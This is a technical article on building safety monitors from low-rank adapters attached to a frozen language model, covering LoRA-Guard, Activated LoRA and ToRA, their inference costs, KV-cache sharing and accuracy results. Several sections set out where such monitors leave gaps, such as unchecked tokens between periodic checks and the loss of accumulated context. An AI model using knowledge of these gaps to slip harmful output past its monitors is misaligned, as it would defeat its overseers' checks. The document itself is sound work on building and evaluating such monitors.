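# Low-rank adapters that monitor a frozen language model as it generates: design, cost and limits

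## How a language model generates text, and what a low-rank adapter adds

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies usually train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but the refusals are unreliable. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge current training methods too weak to rely on alone, so they turn to monitoring. A monitor automatically scores text for a fault, such as help with a cyberattack or an invented citation, and raises an alarm when the score is high.

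One way to monitor a language model is to have a second one read everything that passes through it. Kramár and colleagues estimate that this can up to double the cost of the service if the two models are comparably capable. Low-rank adapters are a cheaper alternative. Engineers add a small set of trainable weights to the language model that writes the text (the base model), keep its original weights fixed, and train the new ones to evaluate the text. How much this saves depends on which parts of the base model's work take the most time.

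### Inside a transformer

Most language models today are transformers, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes as a stack of identical layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. The model first turns every token into a vector, or list of numbers. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each block computes a correction and adds it to the vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. After the last layer, a matrix called the output head converts the newest token's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software uses those scores to draw the next token.

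Attention moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies a token's hidden state by three weight matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. It then compares the query of token t with the keys of all tokens up to t, and uses the results to take a weighted average of their values:

output_t = Σ a_i v_i, where a = softmax(q_t · k_i / √d) over all i ≤ t

Here d is the length of a key, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Each layer runs many of these attention computations, called heads, in parallel.

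The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector, applies a simple nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to the original length. According to Patel and Singh, these blocks contain about two thirds of the model's weights.

### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

A token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so nothing written later can change its keys and values. *Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software can therefore compute them once and store them in a KV cache. Without this cache, the model would have to process the whole text again for every new token. In the feed-forward blocks, the work of producing n tokens grows with n² without a cache and with n when there is one (*All About Transformer Inference*, in How To Scale Your Model).

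Generation has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the entire prompt in one parallel pass and fills the cache. In decoding, it handles one token per pass. Each pass computes the newest token's query, key and value, reads the older keys and values from the cache, adds the new key and value to the cache, and picks the next token. A 500-token answer takes about 500 passes through the model.

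The cache stores 2 × layers × key-value heads × head length numbers for each token, at two bytes per number. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of length 128, so it needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token. Patel and Singh list cache sizes of 537 MB for a text of about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 GB for one of 128,000, which is more than the 16 GB that the weights take up. A monitor with its own cache also needs memory for each token.

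### Why decoding for one user leaves arithmetic idle

A chip must fetch a weight from memory before multiplying by it. During prefill, the chip can use each fetched weight for hundreds or thousands of prompt tokens. During decoding for a single user, it uses the weight for only one token and must fetch it again for the next. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, therefore describe prefill as often compute bound and decoding as memory bound.

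When a model generates text for one user, memory speed limits it far more than arithmetic does. An Nvidia H100 reads memory at about 3.3 terabytes per second, according to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*. At that rate, reading the 16 GB of Llama 3 8B for each token takes nearly 5 milliseconds, which limits a single user to roughly 200 tokens per second however fast the chip can multiply. Each two-byte weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or about one operation per byte. Google's TPU v5e chip can do 240 operations in the time it needs to read one byte, according to *How To Scale Your Model*, so one-user decoding would use less than half a percent of its arithmetic capacity. The imbalance has been growing for years. Ma and Patterson note that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose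 17-fold.

A monitor could take advantage of this, because when a second vector passes through the same weights in the same step, the chip does more arithmetic but hardly any more reading. How To Scale Your Model estimates that a 13-billion-weight model on eight TPU chips, with a fairly compact KV cache, takes 4.17 milliseconds per step for one request and 5.60 milliseconds for eight together. The entire increase in that estimate comes from reading eight caches instead of one, so a monitor that could reuse the base model's cache would avoid most of it.

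The saving shrinks on a busy server. Large services batch many users' requests together to use the idle arithmetic capacity, and at around 240 simultaneous requests the TPU v5e would have none to spare in its matrix multiplications. Attention stays memory bound at any batch size, though, because each request has its own cache. The saving is greatest for an assistant on a laptop or phone, decoding for one person.

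### What the adapter computes

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised low-rank adaptation at Microsoft as a cheap way to specialise a large model. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight. Their hypothesis was that the change a new task requires is simple enough to fit into two thin matrices. For a frozen weight matrix W and an input vector x, the adapted layer computes

y = Wx + sB(Ax)

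The matrix A reduces x to r numbers, and B expands them to the length of the layer's output. The number r is the rank, and s is a fixed scaling factor, which Hu and colleagues set to a constant divided by r. Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapter initially adds nothing and the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model.

An adapter of rank r needs r(d_in + d_out) weights, where d_in and d_out are the lengths of the input and output. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights, and a rank-16 adapter adds 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 0.8%. The number of multiplications grows by the same proportion if the software computes Ax first and then multiplies the result by B. Multiplying B by A first would produce a matrix as big as W.

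Rank limits how much an adapter can learn. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports training runs at ranks from 1 to 512. Low-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning at first, then fell behind as they ran out of capacity. Placement also matters. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, but in the later Thinking Machines experiments, adapters on the feed-forward blocks did clearly better than attention adapters, even when both had about the same number of weights.

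Those runs trained models to write or to solve problems. A monitor probably needs less capacity, since a label of "safe" or "unsafe" carries at most one bit of information. Even a rank-1 adapter across all the matrices of Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million weights, by Thinking Machines' count.

After training, an engineer can merge the adapter into the model by computing W + sBA once, storing the result in place of W, and discarding the adapter. The merged model is as small and fast as the original, which was a large part of the appeal for Hu and colleagues. But merging is wrong for a monitor, because the merged weights would process every token the model writes and so change the text the monitor is meant to check. Keeping a separate merged copy alongside the original would avoid this, but would require storing and reading all the weights twice.

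Monitors therefore keep A and B separate from W. *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) turns the adapter on for checking and off for chatting, which restores the original model exactly. Current serving software can also hold many adapters in memory and run them in one batch, as Thinking Machines point out, so a single base model could support several monitors for different faults.

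### Probes, adapter monitors and guard models

An adapter monitor has two alternatives, one that needs less compute and one that needs more. The first is the probe, a small classifier that reads hidden states the base model has already computed. The simplest probe takes a token's hidden state h and returns σ(w · h + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. For Llama 3 8B, this probe has 4,097 trained numbers. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate probe, with about 350,000 weights for a base model of 501 billion. However, a probe can't change the hidden states it reads. Training shaped those states mainly for producing text, so they may contain only a faint trace of the fault the probe is meant to detect.

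The alternative that takes more compute is a guard model, a separate language model trained to classify prompts or responses. Many guard models classify a response only after it is finished, but *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a version that scores each token as it arrives. Both kinds process the text from scratch, with their own weights and KV cache. In *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), Ant Group's Sing Team calls a guard model of this sort an external guardrail and reserves "intrinsic" for monitors that reuse the base model's hidden states.

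An adapter monitor uses the base model's weights, whereas a probe uses only its hidden states. The adapter modifies some of the model's layers for the task of judging, and a small output head reads the result. The two designs can be very similar. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that applies a linear probe to one hidden state and can also include adapters in the preceding layers, so without the adapters it is an ordinary probe.

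| | Probe | Adapter monitor | Guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Hidden states from the base model's normal run | Text or hidden states, processed by the base model's layers plus the adapter | Text, processed by its own layers |
| Typical number of new weights | Thousands to hundreds of thousands | Millions | Hundreds of millions to billions |
| KV cache of its own | No | Depends on how it runs | Yes |
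| Needs access to the base model's internals | Yes | Yes | No |

### Three ways to run an adapter monitor

Once an adapter changes one layer's output for a token, every later layer receives a different input and computes different keys and values. Greenewald and colleagues point out that an ordinary adapter therefore cannot use the KV cache that the base model built, and has to process the whole text again. Designers have addressed this problem in three ways.

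One option is to run a second pass, as in LoRA-Guard. The base model generates text with the adapter off, then the software turns the adapter on and feeds the text through again. The second pass runs at prefill speed, processing many tokens at once, but it delays the verdict and takes more computation as the conversation gets longer. Activated LoRA, the method of Greenewald and colleagues, reduces that computation by applying the adapter only to tokens after a chosen point, so the base model's cache stays valid up to that point.

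Another approach is to judge each token in the same decoding step that processes it, but on a separate path. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) describes a design called ToRA, which splits the token's vector into two copies partway up the model. One copy continues through the plain weights, and the other through the same weights plus the adapter. The chip reads each shared weight once for both copies, using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle, and the adapter doesn't change the generated text.

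The adapter can also stay on inside the generator while it writes, as in the detector of Obeso and colleagues. A single path then handles both generation and monitoring, without a second pass or a second copy of the vector. But the adapter alters the hidden states from which the model picks its next token, so the text can change even though the original weights are frozen. Obeso and colleagues therefore add a term to the training objective that keeps the adapted model's behaviour close to the original model's.

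### Precision, recall and the other measures

A monitor produces scores, and an operator chooses a threshold above which a response counts as flagged. Suppose a monitor scores ten responses, of which four are really unsafe:

| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | unsafe | safe | unsafe | unsafe | safe | safe | unsafe | safe | safe | safe |

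With the threshold at 0.5, the monitor flags five responses, three of them unsafe. Precision, the share of flagged responses that are unsafe, is 3 of 5, or 60%. Recall, the share of unsafe responses that the monitor flags, is 3 of 4, or 75%. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.67, and is low whenever precision or recall is low. The false positive rate, the share of safe responses that the monitor flags, is 2 of 6, or 33%.

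All four numbers depend on the threshold, so we also use two measures of the ranking as a whole, AUC and AUPRC. AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe response scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the unsafe response scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUC is 0.79. Guessing would give 0.5. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each unsafe response, going down the ranking. Here those precisions are 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/7, so the AUPRC is 0.75. Guessing would give about 0.4, the share of responses that are unsafe.

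Precision and AUPRC depend heavily on how rare unsafe responses are. If each safe response in the table were replaced with a hundred copies of itself, recall, the false positive rate and AUC would not change. Precision would fall from 60% to 1.5%, because there would be 200 false alarms and still only three correct ones, and AUPRC would fall to about 0.27. Precision and F1 will therefore be far higher on a test set in which half the examples are unsafe than in ordinary traffic, where most responses are harmless.

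For this reason, researchers often first fix a false-alarm budget, the largest share of safe responses that the monitor may flag, and then report the monitor's recall within that budget. Alfano and colleagues set theirs at 5%, measured on harmless examples they had picked to be difficult. On a service that produces a million safe responses a day, a monitor that flagged 5% of them would raise 50,000 false alarms.

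## Checking the text in a second pass with the adapter switched on

The most direct way to use an adapter monitor is to let the base model finish its answer, then switch the adapter on and run the conversation through the same weights again. Elesedy and colleagues at Samsung's research institute in the UK used this method in LoRA-Guard (2024). They designed it for phones, where a separate guard model can take up as much memory as the chat model. Both models need to understand language, so storing both largely duplicates that ability.

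### Two paths through the same weights

In a chat model, let φ be the embedding, which turns the tokens x into vectors, f the stack of layers and h_chat the output head. LoRA-Guard adds a second path:

generating: h_chat(f(φ(x)))

guarding: h_guard(f′(φ(x)))

Here f′ is f with the adapters on, and h_guard is a new linear head. The head produces one score for whether the text is safe and 14 more for categories of harm, such as privacy violation and self-harm.

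The adapters have rank 32 and are applied only to the matrices that produce queries and keys. In Llama 3.1 8B, the query matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and the key matrix is 4,096 by 1,024, so the adapters add 32 × (4,096 + 4,096) + 32 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 425,984 weights to each layer. The total over 32 layers is 13.6 million weights, or 0.17% of the model. Queries and keys determine which earlier tokens a token attends to, so the adapters work mainly by redirecting attention.

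Switching the adapter off restores the chat model exactly, because training the adapter does not change the frozen weights W. Safety fine-tuning changes W and can damage unrelated skills. A badly trained LoRA-Guard gives bad verdicts, but the chat model's own answers stay the same.

Elesedy and colleagues trained the adapters and the head together on BeaverTails-30k, a set of 30,207 prompts with responses. The responses came from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, and crowd workers marked which of the 14 categories each pair belonged to. A pair in any category counts as unsafe. The training loss gives the overall verdict as much weight as all the categories together:

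loss = ½ × (safe/unsafe loss) + ½ × (average of the 14 category losses)

Each of these is a binary cross-entropy, −w y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), where y is 1 if the label applies and 0 if not, and p is the predicted probability. The factor w is the number of negative training examples divided by the number of positive ones. If one pair in 50 involved animal abuse, w would be 49, giving the positives the same total weight as the negatives.

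### Results on BeaverTails

The table gives results on the BeaverTails test set, at a threshold of 0.5 for the LoRA-Guard and head-only monitors. Llama Guard is Meta's family of guard models.

| Monitor | New weights | AUPRC | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Guard on Llama 3.1 8B | 14 million | .95 | .89 | .88 | .88 | .15 |
| LoRA-Guard on Llama 3.2 1B | 3 million | .94 | .88 | .85 | .87 | .16 |
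| Head only on Llama 3.1 8B | 57,000 | .93 | .80 | .91 | .85 | .30 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8 billion | .89 | .95 | .52 | .68 | .03 |
| Llama Guard 2 8B, fine-tuned on BeaverTails | 8 billion | – | – | – | .85 | .10 |

LoRA-Guard has a far higher F1 than Llama Guard 3, but the comparison favors LoRA-Guard. It was trained on BeaverTails and Llama Guard 3 was not, although Llama Guard 3's training data may overlap with the test set. BeaverTails also has a low bar for labeling text unsafe. Llama Guard 3 had high precision but a recall of only .52, so it was probably applying a stricter standard, and a lower threshold would have caught more unsafe text. The gap is smaller on AUPRC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

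The fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 is a fairer comparison because it was also trained on BeaverTails, though with a different split between training and test data. It has a slightly lower F1 than the adapter and a lower false positive rate. The two look about equally accurate, which is a good result for an adapter several hundred times smaller.

The monitor is still not ready for ordinary traffic. About 57% of the test examples are unsafe, judging by the precision, recall and false positive rate. On a service where nearly everything is harmless, a 15% false positive rate means flagging about one good response in seven. An operator would have to raise the threshold and accept lower recall. LoRA-Guard also did worse on data from other sources, as a later section describes.

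The category scores vary much more than the scores for the overall verdict. For the 8B model, AUPRC was .87 for privacy violation and child abuse, but .32 for terrorism and .24 for misinformation. Some of that spread may only reflect how rare each category is, because rarity lowers AUPRC even when the ranking is equally good. The categories are fixed at training time, so an operator with a different policy would have to retrain the adapter, whereas Llama Guard can in principle take a new list of categories in its prompt.

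### How much the adapters add to the head

Elesedy and colleagues tested whether the adapters matter by training the same output head on the unmodified hidden states. This head-only monitor is a linear probe. On the 8B model, adding the adapters raised F1 from .85 to .88 and cut the false positive rate from .30 to .15.

The halving overstates the adapters' benefit. The head-only monitor also had higher recall, .91 against .88, so at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged more of both the positive and the negative examples. A higher threshold would have removed some of its false alarms but also lowered its recall. The adapters raised AUPRC by only two points, from .93 to .95. For this kind of content, the base model's hidden states already contain most of the information a monitor needs, and a probe can read them without a second pass.

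Another baseline, which prompted the unadapted model to classify whether each exchange described harmful behaviour, performed much worse. The 8B model reached an F1 of .67 with a false positive rate of .71, and the 3B model labelled almost everything harmful. So a model's hidden states can represent the difference between safe and unsafe text quite clearly even if the model classifies that text badly when prompted.

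### Why the second pass starts from nothing

When the check begins, the KV cache already holds the whole conversation, but LoRA-Guard, like any ordinary adapter, can't use it and has to process every token again. Even an adapter on the queries alone would have this problem, because it would change the first layer's output and therefore the keys and values from the second layer onward.

The prompt format is a second obstacle to reusing the cache, but a designer could easily remove it. LoRA-Guard takes each exchange with plain labels for user and agent instead of the turn markers in Llama's usual chat format. A cache is valid only for the exact tokens that produced it, so a monitor can reuse the base model's cache only if it receives the conversation in the same format.

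The monitor could instead keep its own cache from turn to turn and process only the new text, but this would use more memory. At 131,072 bytes per token, a second cache for a 4,000-token conversation takes 524 MB, while the adapter itself takes about 27 MB. Memory use grows with the number of adapters. Wang, Ren and Gui (2026), in *ForkKV*, put the cache for a text of about 32,000 tokens on Llama 3 8B at 4 GB per adapter, or 64 GB for 16 adapters that all read the same text. The 100- to 1,000-fold saving that Elesedy and colleagues report covers only the guard's weights, not this cache or the time the second pass takes.

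### Activated LoRA

Greenewald and colleagues, at IBM Research, removed most of this cost by limiting the adapter to the end of the text. Let t₀ be the position where the adapter switches on, and let the rows of X be the hidden states entering an attention layer. The layer then computes:

| | Tokens before t₀ | Tokens from t₀ on |
|---|---|---|
| Queries Q | X W_Q | X (W_Q + Δ_Q) |
| Keys K | X W_K | X (W_K + Δ_K) |
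| Values V | X W_V | X (W_V + Δ_V) |

Each Δ is the product of an adapter's two thin matrices. With ordinary LoRA, the right-hand column would apply to every token.

The adapted model and the base model compute the same activations for every token before t₀. Each of these tokens enters the first layer as the same vector in both models and is processed with the same weights. It attends only to itself and earlier tokens, which are also processed with the base weights, so its output from the first layer is the same in both models. That output is the input to the second layer, so the same argument applies there and at every later layer. The keys and values before t₀ therefore match those in the base model's cache exactly, and the monitor can read that cache instead of building its own.

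If a monitor checks the user's prompt before the base model answers, the base model can reuse the cache that the monitor filled. Several monitors can also share one cache when reading the same conversation. Only the few tokens after t₀ are specific to one adapter.

Greenewald and colleagues mark the switch with a short invocation sequence after the conversation. For a judge of certainty, the sequence is a four-token header that opens a new turn under the role name "certainty". One token after the header starts, the adapter switches on. The sequence specifies the task and gives the adapted weights a few positions to gather information before the verdict. During training, the adapter applies only to tokens from the switch onward, and the loss includes only the verdict.

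An activated adapter gives its verdict as generated text, such as a digit or a yes or no, so it doesn't need LoRA-Guard's separate head. An operator who wants a score can use the probability the model assigns to the token for "unsafe".

### What the shared cache saves

Let T be the number of tokens in the cache and n the number of new ones, which include the invocation sequence. Leaving out constant factors, Greenewald and colleagues derive these costs for N adapters that check the same text:

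| | Ordinary LoRA | Activated LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Operations up to the first verdict token | N(T + n)² | N × T × n |
| Extra cache entries | N(T + n) | N × n |

For one adapter with 4,000 cached tokens and 20 new ones, ordinary LoRA needs on the order of 4,020² = 16.2 million operations and activated LoRA needs 4,000 × 20 = 80,000, a ratio of about 200. These formulas describe attention. At this length, most of the arithmetic is multiplying tokens by the model's weights, where the ratio is also about 200 because ordinary LoRA processes 4,020 tokens and activated LoRA processes 20. On Llama 3 8B, ordinary LoRA needs 527 MB of extra cache and activated LoRA needs 2.6 MB.

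The measured speedups are much smaller. Greenewald and colleagues timed seven models of up to 14 billion weights. In each test, the base model wrote a 256-token answer, and an adapter then wrote a 16-token evaluation. Activated LoRA made the evaluation 2 to 7 times faster with 250-token prompts, and more than 20 times faster for most models with the longest prompts. The highest speedup was 35-fold.

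A rough calculation shows why the check speeds up by much less than a factor of 200. Let one unit be the time the chip takes to read all the model's weights once. A chip like the TPU v5e can process about 240 tokens in that time, so 20 new tokens take a full unit, the same as 240 would. The ordinary adapter's 4,020 tokens take 4,020 / 240, or about 17 units, which reduces the advantage from 200 to 17. Both adapters then write the remaining 15 tokens of the 16-token evaluation, one per pass, which takes another 15 units. The totals are about 32 and 16 units, so the whole check is only twice as fast for a single conversation.

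The activated adapter has a larger advantage on servers because they process conversations in batches. Greenewald and colleagues used batches as large as the cache memory could hold. With 80 conversations, prefill would take about 1,340 units for the ordinary adapter and about 9 for the activated one. Each of the 15 later passes would take 3.6 units with either adapter, because the chip must now read 80 caches along with the weights. The totals are roughly 1,390 and 64 units, a ratio of 22, which is close to the measurements.

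Timings of a closely related method are also consistent with this. Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, ran adapters on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, from a cache that the base model had filled. With a text of about 8,000 tokens, reusing the cache cut the wait for the first token from 486 to 30 milliseconds, but cut the time for the complete answer only from 582 to 265. With reuse, the wait was 30 milliseconds at every length tested, from 655 tokens up, which suggests a fixed delay that cache reuse does not remove.

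A monitor can avoid much of that remaining time by giving its verdict in the first token after the invocation sequence, which removes the 15 later passes. In the single-conversation estimate, this raises the speedup from 2 to about 17.

### Whether the restriction costs accuracy

An activated adapter has less freedom than an ordinary one, so it might judge less well. Greenewald and colleagues compared the two on seven tasks, drawn at random from a collection of about 1,000, and on four models: Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For every combination of task, model and adapter type, they tried four ranks and five learning rates, for a total of 1,120 training runs, and kept the version that did best on validation data.

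The median difference between ordinary and activated LoRA was zero, and ordinary LoRA led by 0.6 percentage points on average. But individual results varied widely. With Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary LoRA scored 86% and activated LoRA 35% on rewriting Hindi sentences, while on writing questions about social situations they scored 52% and 89%. One test set had only 11 questions. The researchers' statistical test found no significant difference between the methods, but with data this noisy it could easily have missed a real one.

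The four multiple-choice tasks are the most relevant to monitoring, because a monitor also picks from a few fixed answers. Activated LoRA led by an average of 3.1 points on these tasks but trailed by 5.4 on the three that required free text, mostly because of the Hindi task.

The team also trained judges for practical use on IBM's own Granite 3.2 8B. One estimates how likely the base model's answer is to be right, as a digit from 0 (5%) to 9 (95%). To produce its training labels, the researchers collected the base model's answers to many benchmark questions and recorded which were correct. They then asked the model whether each answer was correct, and trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict the truth from the final hidden state. After calibration, the probe's probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 2 percentage points on average. The adapter learned to reproduce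 the probe's estimates.

The activated version of this judge was off by 0.49 steps on average and the ordinary version by 0.50, where one step is 10 percentage points. These errors show how closely each adapter matches the probe it was trained to imitate, and only indirectly how well it spots wrong answers. The judge also works only on answers from its own base model, because it learned what that model tends to get right.

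The other judge decides whether a set of documents contains the answer to a user's question, so that the base model can decline to answer when they don't. On SQuADRUN, a set of single questions with supporting text, the activated adapter had a weighted F1 of 82.2 and the ordinary one 77.4. Most of the gain came from catching more unanswerable questions, as recall on these rose from 68% to 81%. On a benchmark of longer conversations, the two adapters scored almost the same, at 86.2 and 86.1. The same team's jailbreak detector is covered later, with the evidence on unfamiliar data.

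Activated adapters sometimes need a higher rank. Greenewald and colleagues suggest this is because an ordinary adapter can change the keys and values of the conversation itself, and so store compressed information in them for later tokens to use. An activated adapter has to use the keys and values the base model computed, and learn queries that extract the information its task requires. This makes it similar to a probe, but far more flexible, because it can attend to the whole conversation again at every layer. They found rank 32 sufficient in most cases and never used a higher one. A higher rank adds little time. They ran the timing tests with rank 32 for activated LoRA and rank 8 for ordinary LoRA, and saw very little change when the ranks matched.

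### Sharing the cache on a real server

Serving software normally prevents adapters from sharing a cache, which is correct for ordinary LoRA. vLLM, a widely used open-source system, divides each cache into blocks and labels every block with a hash of its tokens, the previous block's hash and the adapter's identity. Two requests can share a block only if the labels match. In *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025), Li, Greenewald and colleagues removed the adapter's identity from the labels of blocks that come before the adapter is switched on. They also added a mask that selects each layer's plain output for tokens before that point and its adapted output for the rest.

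A log that tdoublep (2025), a vLLM developer, posted with the code in *[Model] Activated LoRA* shows the reuse at work. The base model answered the question "What is MIT?", and a certainty judge then checked the answer. Of the judge's 139 input tokens, 128 came from the cache and only 11 needed processing. (The answer wrongly called MIT a member of the Ivy League, and the judge put its certainty at 85.75%.)

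Li and colleagues measured the system on models of 8, 70 and 123 billion weights, again with a 256-token answer and a 16-token evaluation. With a prompt of about 65,000 tokens, the largest model finished the evaluation up to 58 times faster than with ordinary LoRA and produced its first token more than 100 times sooner. Prefill alone sped up by at most 45 times, and the rest of the gain came largely from shorter queues. Requests queue when every check requires a long prefill, and with ordinary adapters this began at prompts as short as 512 tokens. The queues also delayed the base model's next answer, so slow monitoring can hold up the conversation.

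These figures are for an adapter that has not yet processed any of the conversation. If the same ordinary adapter had checked the previous turn and its cache were still in memory, it would have less to recompute and the gap would be smaller.

The savings also depend on the base model's cache still being in memory when the check runs. In a test with 500 requests arriving at random times, the speedup grew as requests came faster, but with long texts it then fell because the server ran out of cache memory and overwrote blocks before the adapters could use them. On a busy server, it is therefore better to run the monitor as soon as the answer is complete.

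Activated LoRA has had a mixed reception from the maintainers of this software. In October 2025, vLLM's maintainers declined to include tdoublep's code "for now", after one of them said they could probably support only the more common LoRA variants. GitHub automatically closed the proposal in February 2026, so the published timings come from a modified copy of vLLM. Goodhart, however, in *aLoRA Support*, added the method to llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers. IBM's *granite switch 4.1 8b preview* (2026) packages 12 activated adapters, including some from IBM's Guardian safety library, with their base model in a single file that runs on vLLM. On its project page for *granite switch*, IBM promises "no memory or latency overhead". That claim is too strong, because each adapter still has to process its own tokens and write its verdict.

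### Sharing a cache with ordinary adapters

Many existing adapters were not trained to use the base model's cache, and retraining them takes work. The crudest shortcut is to give them the cache anyway and accept the mismatch. Rajput tried this with two such adapters. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 54.4% to 49.8%, although the drop was only 0.8 points in a second training run with a different random seed. On questions about a text of roughly 2,000 tokens, F1 fell from 69.4 to 62.8. Wang and colleagues found that the same shortcut lowered scores by 5.4 points on average, but in one case the score fell from 39.8 to 17.8.

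Wang and colleagues' own system, ForkKV, shares only part of the cache. An adapted key or value is xW + (xA)B, where x is the hidden state as a row vector. The first term doesn't contain the adapter's weights, so all adapters share one copy of it. For each adapter, the system also stores xA, which at rank 16 has 16 numbers, compared with 1,024 for xW. This reduces the 64 GB for 16 adapters to about 5 GB. *LRAgent* (2026) divides the value cache in the same way.

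The division is exact only in the first layer. In later layers, each adapter has already altered x, so the shared copy of xW is slightly wrong for all but one of them. In ForkKV's tests, this lowered scores by 0.71 points on average. ForkKV handled up to three times as many requests as standard servers when memory was short, but it was slower under a light load.

When engineers update an adapter in the middle of a conversation, even its own cache becomes out of date. *LiveLoRA* (2026) addresses this by converting the cache from one version of the adapter to the next.

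Anyone building a new monitor has to train an adapter anyway and can train an activated one, so I see little reason to accept an approximate cache.

### How often to check

An activated adapter leaves the base model's cache intact, so it can check an answer several times while the base model is still writing. For a single user, each check takes about one extra pass through the weights if the verdict is a single token. Checking a 500-token answer every 50 tokens adds 10 passes to about 500, or 2%. But as many as 49 unsafe tokens can appear before the next check. Checking after every token would close that gap but double the number of passes.

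## Generating and checking in the same decoding step

A monitor can judge every token without doubling the number of forward passes if it runs inside the passes the base model already makes. ToRA (Tandem of low-Rank Adapters) does this. Zibakhsh and colleagues at the University of California San Diego designed it for assistants that run on a user's own computer, where it can use the arithmetic capacity that decoding for one person leaves idle.

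Other researchers have used the same spare capacity for other purposes. *Decode-Branch Transformers* (2026) describes a model that runs a second computation alongside the main one during decoding, using the same weights and KV cache. *SimpleTool* (2026) describes a system for fast function calls and reports an average per-token efficiency of 93% when decoding eight rows in parallel, on models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. A monitor is harder to add because its row needs some weights of its own and must not affect the base model's row.

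### The path of one token

Zibakhsh and colleagues built ToRA on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 28 layers, whose hidden states have 1,024 entries. One decoding step goes as follows:

1. The base model takes the newest token through its first 14 layers and the attention block of the fifteenth, as it would without a monitor.
2. Just before the feed-forward block of the fifteenth layer, the software copies the token's vector. One copy continues as the base model's and the other becomes the monitor's.
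3. Both copies go through the remaining 14 feed-forward blocks and 13 attention blocks. The base model's copy meets only the original weights. In every feed-forward block, the monitor's copy also goes through an adapter.
4. The base model's copy reaches the output head, which scores the next token. The monitor's copy reaches a small classification head with two outputs, one for a harmful prompt and one for a harmful response.
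5. If the response score reaches a threshold, the software can stop the answer at that token.

The prompt score is used only at the last token of the prompt, so the monitor can classify the request before the base model writes anything.

Unlike LoRA-Guard, which adapts the query and key matrices, ToRA leaves the attention weights unchanged. Its adapters affect attention only indirectly, by changing the vector that one layer passes to the next and therefore the query that the next layer computes.

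### Attention without a history

For the newest token t, let q′, k′ and v′ be the query, key and value that the monitor's copy produces in a layer above the branch. Let K and V be the keys and values that the base model cached in that layer for earlier tokens. The monitor's attention output is

o′_t = softmax(q′_t · [K_<t ; k′_t] / √d) [V_<t ; v′_t]

The semicolon denotes appending the monitor's key or value to the cached list. The monitor therefore uses the base model's keys and values for all earlier tokens, and a key and value changed by its adapters only for the current token. The software then discards k′ and v′. The base model never uses them, and it stores its own key and value for the token as usual.

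An activated adapter also reads the base model's cache, but it keeps its own cache for tokens after it is switched on. Greenewald and colleagues note that neither the base model nor other adapters can reuse this separate cache. ToRA in effect switches its adapters on at the newest token, reads the verdict at that same token and keeps no adapter cache.

The drawback is that the monitor has no memory of its own. Suppose an answer lists ten chemicals, each harmless by itself. An adapter with its own cache could detect at the fourth chemical that the list is starting to resemble a recipe for poison, store that in the token's key and value, and read it back at the tenth. ToRA's monitor has to recompute this at every token from the base model's cache, using the layers above the branch. That cache may well be enough, since continuing a text also requires information about where it is going.

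To measure the loss, Zibakhsh and colleagues trained two monitors that adapted all 28 layers, one with the shared cache and one with a separate cache. On complete texts, the monitor with the shared cache had an average F1 (out of 100) of 81.4 for responses and 86.7 for prompts. The other scored 81.2 and 86.5, so the separate cache brought no measurable gain. The researchers didn't repeat the comparison on unfinished text, where evidence builds up gradually and a separate cache might help more.

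Training also takes less compute because the monitor keeps no history. Its output at one token never depends on what it computed at another, so a single pass of the frozen base model over a training text supplies the vectors at the branch and the keys and values above it, which are all the monitor needs. The monitor's path then runs only at tokens that have labels. An adapter with its own cache would also have to process all the tokens before them.

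### How the cache grows

The size of a separate cache would grow linearly with the length of the text, and the total memory traffic it adds over a whole answer would grow quadratically. Zibakhsh and colleagues write that both would grow quadratically, which is incorrect for the cache's size.

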